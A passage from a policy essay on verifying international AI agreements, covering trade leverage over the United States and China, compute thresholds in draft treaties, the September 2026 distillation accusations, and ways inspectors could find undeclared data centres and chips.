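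Governments could instead rely on the security exception, which covers action a state "considers necessary" for its essential security. Trager and colleagues treat this as strong protection, but WTO panels decided in 2019 that they could review such claims, and in 2022 they rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, and the case stalled because the Appellate Body has had no judges for years. The EU, China, Japan and some others have agreed on a substitute appeals process, so China could get a binding ruling against a European ban. The United States has not joined it, and would be more likely to respond with tariffs than a WTO complaint.

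### Whether the United States or China would give way

Trager thinks both countries would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), on which he models his proposal, grew from 16 members to 40. American AI companies depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips, and they need foreign customers to help pay for their data centres.

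Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a related proposal for the "middle powers", countries with large markets but few frontier developers. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and safety testing before release, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The EU's AI Act is a precedent, though its duties are modest.

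The case against this leverage is that the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States holds about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the other countries refused to trade in AI with both, they would have to manage with about a tenth of the world's capacity. Mexico gave way because it needed the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines, and in AI the middle powers are likewise the more dependent side.

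The countries with the most physical leverage are poorly placed to use it. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML, in the Netherlands, uses American components in its most advanced machines. The United States has shown it will retaliate over technology rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. A group of countries would be harder to intimidate than Canada alone, but Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected "overly burdensome regulation", as Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) notes.

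China has already lost access to many of the best chips and chipmaking machines, so threatening to withhold them adds little. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that the American controls moved Chinese chipmaking to domestic suppliers without stopping it, citing the chips that China's SMIC made for a Huawei phone within a year. The controls may still have slowed China, given its much smaller share of computing capacity. China would also keep many of its customers. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries to keep buying Chinese models if they are cheaper, whatever Washington says.

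Both governments also have concerns beyond sales. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each fears that if it slows down, the other will accelerate (Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*). He still thinks China may want international controls, because uncontrolled AI could threaten its social stability. If so, the offer of chips might help persuade China to agree, but only if a certificate came with a real promise to sell them.

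Exclusion is therefore unlikely to force either country to accept rules it opposes. It is more likely to work on countries that want to import chips and host large data centres but do not build frontier models, because these countries resemble the economies that grey-listing hurts most. Certifying them would make it harder for a developer to escape regulation by moving. For American developers, LaForge and Orr's condition on companies is more promising than a condition on countries, because a company could accept outside testing to keep its customers in Europe, Japan and India even if the US government refused to seek a certificate.

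## What counts as unauthorised AI development

A country can fail certification because its rules or its regulator are weak, even if nobody there has built a forbidden model. A body that looks for forbidden models needs a separate rule defining them. The thresholds in existing drafts differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Unauthorised, undeclared, clandestine and unsafe

Unauthorised development means building or improving an AI model in breach of an agreed limit, licence or ban. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: a training run above a FLOP limit, and a run without the licence it needed. It lists unauthorised data centres separately, because an agreement might also restrict the size of a data centre or the way its chips are connected. A forbidden run is unauthorised even if a government announces it publicly.

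A site or training run is undeclared if someone had a duty to report it and did not, and clandestine if someone is deliberately hiding it. Under the strictest draft, a university that forgot to register 20 H100 chips would have an undeclared site but not a clandestine one. Development is unsafe if it could cause serious harm, whether or not the rules allow it. The OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face was unsafe, but it broke no international limit.

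A compute limit can also catch harmless projects. A hospital group that trained a very large model to read scans without approval might break the limit and endanger nobody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, treats any unapproved development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical and other harmless projects in advance. This presumption means inspectors don't have to prove intent, but it puts the hospital in the same category as a secret state programme, so the penalties would have to distinguish between them.

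### Hard cases

Suppose a developer is licensed to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run but uses 7 × 10^25 because the model was still improving. The run is unauthorised, but the regulator already knows which company, building and chips were involved. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would receive the training code and a compute estimate beforehand, and a run that exceeded the treaty's limit would have to stop until the technical body let it resume. If the run exceeded only an ordinary licence, a national regulator could fine the company. An international body would need to step in only if the regulator knew about the breach and did nothing, which would be a reason to review the country's certificate.

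A developer can also divide a run to stay under a limit, as the customer in Arvenia did. Scher and colleagues' draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work on the same job, and forbids splitting up or rotating chips to avoid the rule. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a hidden cluster a problem of detection, and a run spread over several companies or countries a problem of accounting and attribution. The body may already have all the evidence of a divided run in its files, under different names.

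Splitting a training run into successive rounds is harder to rule out. The draft bans any single round of further training above 10^23 FLOP, so ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be legal but add up to nine times the limit. Inspectors would see these rounds, since they must approve anything above 10^22 FLOP, but the treaty would be clearer if it counted the total compute used to train each model.

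The limit on further training exists mainly because of models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but they might stop large modifications. Small modifications would still be authorised, though they can also be dangerous, because a small set of examples can be enough to strip a model of its safeguards. By the rule of thumb for training compute, adjusting all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a four-hundredth of the level at which monitoring starts.

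Whether a secret military project counts as unauthorised depends on whom the rules bind. The civilian scheme of Trager and colleagues does not cover military projects, so a secret one could be unsafe without being unauthorised. MIRI's treaty binds governments as well as companies, so the same project would be a violation. But Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive military data centres, which would leave their rivals in doubt even if nothing forbidden was happening there. A civilian body should at least report such sites as "not covered", since calling the country compliant would imply that someone had inspected them.

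### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A limit on training compute counts only the new model's training, so a developer could stay well below the limit and still acquire some of the abilities of a model far above it.

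On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the Chinese companies breaching the American companies' terms of use and extracting proprietary capabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions where distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

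The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This error does not refute the main charge. Anthropic has made a similar charge, alleging that three Chinese laboratories held 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An international body would still want to see the underlying logs before making a finding.

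China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that distillation was a common and neutral practice, and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It promised countermeasures if Washington acted. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The same official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

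No international agreement limits distillation, so whatever the facts, this is not unauthorised development, though it may be a breach of contract. States that wanted to cover distillation could add the stronger model's training compute to the new model's total, but almost every new model would then exceed the limit, because so much online text now comes from AI. Scher and colleagues' draft is more workable. Under it, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Generating training data counts as a technique, so the technical body could leave some kinds of distillation off the list.

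### The limits in draft agreements

The lowest proposed threshold for a ban is 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) recommended this as a global cap and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later, when several near-frontier models were already above it (they put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24). They argue that because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, the limit should be below the level that seems likely to be dangerous, with a margin for improvements in methods. Their proposal would allow existing models to stay in use.

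American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would have to give written approval for each training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop frontier training by controlling chips, clusters and supply chains. The proposed ban starts at 10^25 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the limits in several proposals. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra duties.

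Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, both set the ban at 10^27 FLOP and would regulate models from 10^25 FLOP upwards. Both aim to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre's proposal also aims to prevent AI that fully matches human generality, while letting companies build less capable systems under supervision. The two proposals leave much more room for commercial development than MIRI's treaty, but growth in training compute may soon use up that room. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A developer that kept to that pace after Llama 3.1 in July 2024 would reach 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2026.

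*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal both limit computing speed as well as total computation, and the speed limit can matter more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, a developer would need just over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre allows ten times the speed, which cuts the time to about four months.

### From a limit to the size of a site

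A compute limit also determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a real training run, so

days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Limit (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
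| 10^24 | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues say 16 H100s would need around a week to do 10^22 operations, but that assumes the chips run at their theoretical maximum. A more realistic estimate is 18 days, which makes their rule slightly safer than they suggest. The table also shows why they set the chip limit so low. Anyone who stayed within it would need five years to break the ban on large runs.

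A violator willing to spend a year on training can use a smaller site. About 80 H100s are then enough for 10^24 FLOP, 800 for 10^25 and 80,000 for 10^27. Eighty chips would cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices and draw about as much power as a large supermarket. Satellites start to miss data centres below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so of the three bans, only the one at 10^27 forces a violator to build a site that is easy to see from above. The stricter limits give more protection in principle but are much harder for inspectors to enforce.

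### Why the limit has to fall

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year as training methods improve, but estimates of the rate of improvement vary enormously. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average and 16-fold from the median of the same data.

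Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, or 10,000 chips for a month. If the compute required fell tenfold a year, the same model would take 1,000 chips next year, 100 the year after and 10 in the third year, fewer than even the strictest draft would monitor. If it fell threefold a year, the model would still take about 370 chips after three years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, three chips would be enough after two years. Inspectors might therefore have about nine years if the requirement halved each year, or less than two if it fell sixtyfold, before they were looking for 16 chips in something the size of a cupboard. Nobody can yet say which rate is closer to the truth.

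A ban on large training runs might itself slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new network design, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger runs. In one of its comparisons, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any proposed limit, and Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, which can improve without larger runs.

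Somebody would also have to keep lowering the limit. In MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body can change it at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. Each reduction would hurt some companies more than others, so agreement would not be automatic. Training limits also don't cover a newer way of improving results, letting a finished model work longer on each question. Aguirre's cap has an advantage over the simpler bans because it covers the compute used to run a model as well as to train it.

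### How much certainty is enough

No search will find every hidden chip, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same question in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

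The two governments based their offers of three and seven inspections a year on how much risk of cheating, and of spying by inspectors, each would accept, not on seismology. Suppose 50 tremors a year had looked suspicious and one was really a test. Inspectors choosing at random would have found it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved their chances, but a cheat could still have hoped to escape under either offer. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and never settled the matter. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

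An AI agreement would need at least three such judgements: how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how soon. Technical experts can say what each choice would require, but whether a 10 per cent chance of missing a run of 10^25 FLOP is tolerable depends on what a government thinks the resulting model could do and how much it trusts the other side. Daley also warns that opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is worthless, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did when they argued that explosions could be muffled in huge underground caverns.

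A member of MIRI's treaty team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even if governments carried out the plan. He thinks this is probably few enough, partly because hidden chips wear out. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that 10,000 chips in one place would exceed in three days. His optimism makes more sense if the unmonitored chips are scattered among many owners, or if governments are as frightened as he expects and threaten to destroy the data centres of anyone who cheats.

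Less ambitious agreements can tolerate more doubt. Daley considers one in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other but neither has to stop. A missed run would be an unpleasant surprise under that agreement, but under a ban it could mean one side had gained a decisive lead by cheating.

### Finding a breach before it pays off

For Wasil and colleagues, timely detection means finding a breach before a country gains any meaningful advantage from it. The IAEA similarly times its checks on nuclear material by how quickly a state could make the material into part of a bomb, which for separated plutonium means about a month.

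An unauthorised training run usually has to be detected before training ends. Daley writes that a system that catches a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. Once copies exist, nobody can prove that the owner has deleted them all.

Larger sites are easier to find but leave inspectors less time to react. At 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days. If inspectors need ten days to notice it, five to get a decision and five to gain entry, they arrive nine days before it ends. At 100,000 chips, the run ends on the third day, so inspectors would have to find the site during construction or already have instruments inside it. Runs could also finish between reports. MIRI's treaty requires an updated register of chips at least every 90 days, and 1,000 chips that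 disappeared just after one update could complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP before the next. The treaty tries to prevent this by requiring approval for every transfer of chips.

How early a regulator needs to detect a violation depends on the rule's purpose. If a licensed company exceeds its limit by a fifth, a regulator that finds out six months later can still fine it or take the model off the market, and other companies will see the consequences. If the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single forbidden model could cause, finding out six months later is close to useless.

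## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors can look for a hidden data centre by searching for the building, or by counting the world's chips and tracing any that are missing. Buildings become hard to find when they hold fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A chip count can cover data centres of any size, but nobody has kept complete records of the chips already sold.

| Method | What it shows | Whose help it needs | Where it fails |
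|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Building work, cooling equipment, generators | Nobody's | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aircraft and drones | The same in finer detail | The state that controls the airspace | At about the same size |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that barely changes between day and night | Power companies | Ambiguous at 10,000, little use at 1,000 |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Someone who can get close | Can check a suspected site but not search for one |
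| Production and sales accounts | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chip makers and their customers | Chips sold before the accounts began |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chip makers and owners | Chips without the feature |
| Financial and customs records | Payments and shipments | Banks and customs authorities | Purchases of a few million dollars |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the staff know | Staff willing to talk | Small, loyal teams |
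| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | States willing to share it | Unknown to outsiders |

### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The research group Epoch AI, which maps large AI sites, looks for this equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It also estimates a site's power by counting and measuring the fans. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts,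 far too much for the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten use cooling equipment to work out how small a data centre must be before satellite images stop being useful for finding it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That combination stands out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

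The main test of this reasoning used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

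Some much larger sites are harder to recognise than the test suggests. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Amazon is not trying to hide these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, which would help inspectors. However, newer chips do more work for each unit of heat. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, 10 megawatts of computing equipment does the work of nearly 12,000 H100s, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

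Searching a whole country is also much harder than checking a known address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and finds that the images are better suited to tracking construction than to finding unknown data centres. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, for example, a developer announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

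Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set covering a country the size of China would cost about $140 million, and inspectors would need new sets regularly. Software can do the first sorting, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of a country's 100,000 large buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 100 sites.

Electricity records can narrow the list. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, and a power company would notice a 10-megawatt customer. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also have steady loads, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and most of them have nothing to do with frontier AI.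 A 1-megawatt customer could be a large hotel or a cold store, and the United States alone has millions of customers that draw about 0.1 megawatts. The records may also be unreliable, because the suspected government may own the power company.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one with 100,000 would be difficult.

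### How this compares with the proposed limits

The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's approximation of 1 kilowatt per chip and the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. The last column applies to sites that nobody is hiding.

| H100s | Power | Cost of chips | Largest training run in a year | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Almost none |
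| 1,000 | 1 MW | $31 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Low |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $310 million | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Good |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Very good |

In a year, a site just small enough to escape satellite detection could therefore do about 13 times as much computation as a ban at 10^25 FLOP allows, and about 130 times as much as MIRI's ban at 10^24 allows. Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a ban at 10^27, and more useful still for confirming that nobody has secretly built a site comparable to the largest ones. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s, almost 150 times the size at which satellite images become unreliable.

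### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the maximum size of a hidden site by subtracting traceable chips from total sales. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold 20.2 million frontier AI chips. (The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be smaller.) Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of these to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

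Most of the 3.36 million are probably in ordinary use, and an owner missing from Epoch AI's list of large companies is not necessarily hiding anything. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the other owners include smaller cloud companies, state-supported projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. CoreWeave, one of these cloud companies, probably owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI, which had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents.

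Tracing a chip to an owner does not locate it either. A company based in one country may keep its chips in another, and a government could take over a known company's chips for a secret project. The million is therefore not a firm limit. It is also within the margin of error, since a 5 per cent error in the total would add or remove another million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an error of this size in April 2026, when the group found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. An uncertainty of a million H100-equivalents is large, given that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million in December 2025 for all its research, training and services.

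By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located 46 per cent of the world's chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so the share still unlocated is very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report a figure of 15 per cent, which dates from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* then counted 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of about 15 million worldwide. By 31 March 2026 Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26 per cent, according to its analysis *Largest AI Data Center*. The share reached 44 per cent in September, across 86 sites.

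Epoch AI, a private group, found almost half of the world's AI computing capacity in about a year without any right to enter a building. This is encouraging, but it was not much of a test of finding concealed sites. Although 404 Media's article on the work is titled *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI finds most of the sites through company announcements, news reports and building permits. In Mississippi, for example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County and then recognised the buildings in satellite images.

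The unlocated 54 per cent includes many sites below 100 megawatts and many outside the United States, where Epoch AI has looked less, so these sites are not necessarily all hidden. The researchers are unlikely to find the rest as quickly, because the largest and best-publicised sites were the easiest to find. An international body could do better by requiring owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with the sales records.

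### Payments, customs records and missing chips

American export controls show how well chip accounting works against people trying to evade it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total. Public allegations, many unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000.

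The researchers infer the rest from how much smuggling they think goes unnoticed. They assume that journalists and authorities detected about a quarter of it, but allow for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate could be far off, but even its lower end would fill 29 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Inventory records can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalogue equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, but investigators can ask Megaspeed to explain it.

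Customs records can expose similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference deserves an inquiry. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, long after most of the servers had arrived.

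Financial records would have the same two weaknesses. A bank might question a new company that spends $310 million on 10,000 chips, but 80 chips, enough to break the strictest ban within a year, cost about as much as a few pieces of hospital equipment. Investigators also often reconstruct the payments only after the chips are delivered, by which time a training run may have finished.

### Informers and intelligence agencies

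In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the methods based on people closest to ready, because the technical ones need much more research before they can withstand a determined cheat. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

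Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large sites because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If 20 know, it is 18 per cent. In practice people's decisions are linked, because a state that punishes informers harshly can frighten all 200. Rewards, asylum and a secure way to report would raise the odds, but Baker and colleagues rightly say it is unclear how well such programmes work.

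Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders and intercept messages without the target government's consent, and they may find sites that public methods miss. An international body would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on what its members chose to share. A member might withhold a tip to protect its source, or pass on a false one to embarrass a rival. The body would therefore need a way to check tips before accusing anyone, such as new satellite images or a visit.

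### How much several methods add

Suppose each of three methods finds half of all hidden sites. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss a site is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

so together they find about 88 per cent. Now suppose 30 per cent of hidden sites are so small or so well protected that no method has any chance of finding them. If each method still finds half of all sites, it must find about 71 per cent of the others and miss 29 per cent. The chance that all three miss a site is then

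0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.32

so they find only 68 per cent, although each method is as good as before. Even a dozen more methods with the same blind spot could not bring the figure above 70 per cent. For a government that begins with a 10 per cent suspicion of a hidden site, a fruitless search lowers the suspicion to 1.4 per cent in the independent case and 3.4 per cent in the other.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent. They are partly independent, because a building with ordinary-looking cooling may still use a suspicious amount of electricity, but both signals weaken as a site gets smaller. A government that controls the airspace, the power companies and the press can also obstruct several methods at once. The most useful combinations are of methods that fail for different reasons. For example, a satellite search depends on heat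 and equipment at the site, while a chip account depends on records kept by factories in Taiwan or South Korea, which the suspected government probably cannot alter.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The IAEA's experience in Iraq is the strongest argument for scepticism. Throughout the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported nothing missing. Meanwhile, thousands of people were working on a secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and a defector helped them understand what they were looking for.

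The inspectors had done the job governments gave them, which was to check declared material, so Iraq is poor evidence that a search for undeclared material would have failed. It does show that regular visits to declared sites can produce years of clean reports while a large undeclared programme continues nearby. An AI body that inspected only registered data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

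Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is a better example for optimists. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and commercial satellite images soon showed large halls under construction. When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found about 160 assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a complex designed for about 50,000. Iran had not yet put any uranium into them, so the plant was discovered before it produced anything, though more through informants and intelligence than through routine inspections. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its agreement at the time required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by requiring states to declare data centres when construction starts.

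Inspectors later proved that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium at a small workshop in Tehran and failed to declare the tests. They found particles of enriched uranium there, even though Iran had extensively renovated the building. Computing leaves no comparable physical trace, so once someone removes the chips from a room, nothing there shows which model the chips trained.

The American and British governments made the opposite error about Iraq in early 2003, when they insisted that it had revived its weapons programmes. The IAEA's inspectors, who had been back in the country for more than three months, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion confirmed that there was none. Intelligence can help inspectors decide where to look, as it did in Iran, but a body that repeated its members' claims without checking them would sometimes make false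 accusations.

Nuclear inspectors have also had more time than AI inspectors would. Iraq worked on enrichment for most of a decade, and Natanz needed years of further work before it could produce much enriched uranium. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a forbidden training run may then take only weeks. A tip as late as the one about Natanz might still come in time if the violator was building a new site, but probably not if it was using an existing one.

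### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that buildings may be hard to find, that several smaller sites can increasingly work together as one, and that chips are closer to the activity governments want to control. The chip supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their high-speed memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

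Under a tracking scheme, the factory would register each chip, and the international body would follow it through packaging, sale and installation at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would still work if the compute limit fell, because inspectors would account for every chip. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, and even a future one would probably be larger than the data centres it supplied. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it began.

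Even very small losses would matter. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If half of one per cent disappeared, that would be enough for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The scheme would also need to cover China's own production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but that is still far more than a violator would need.

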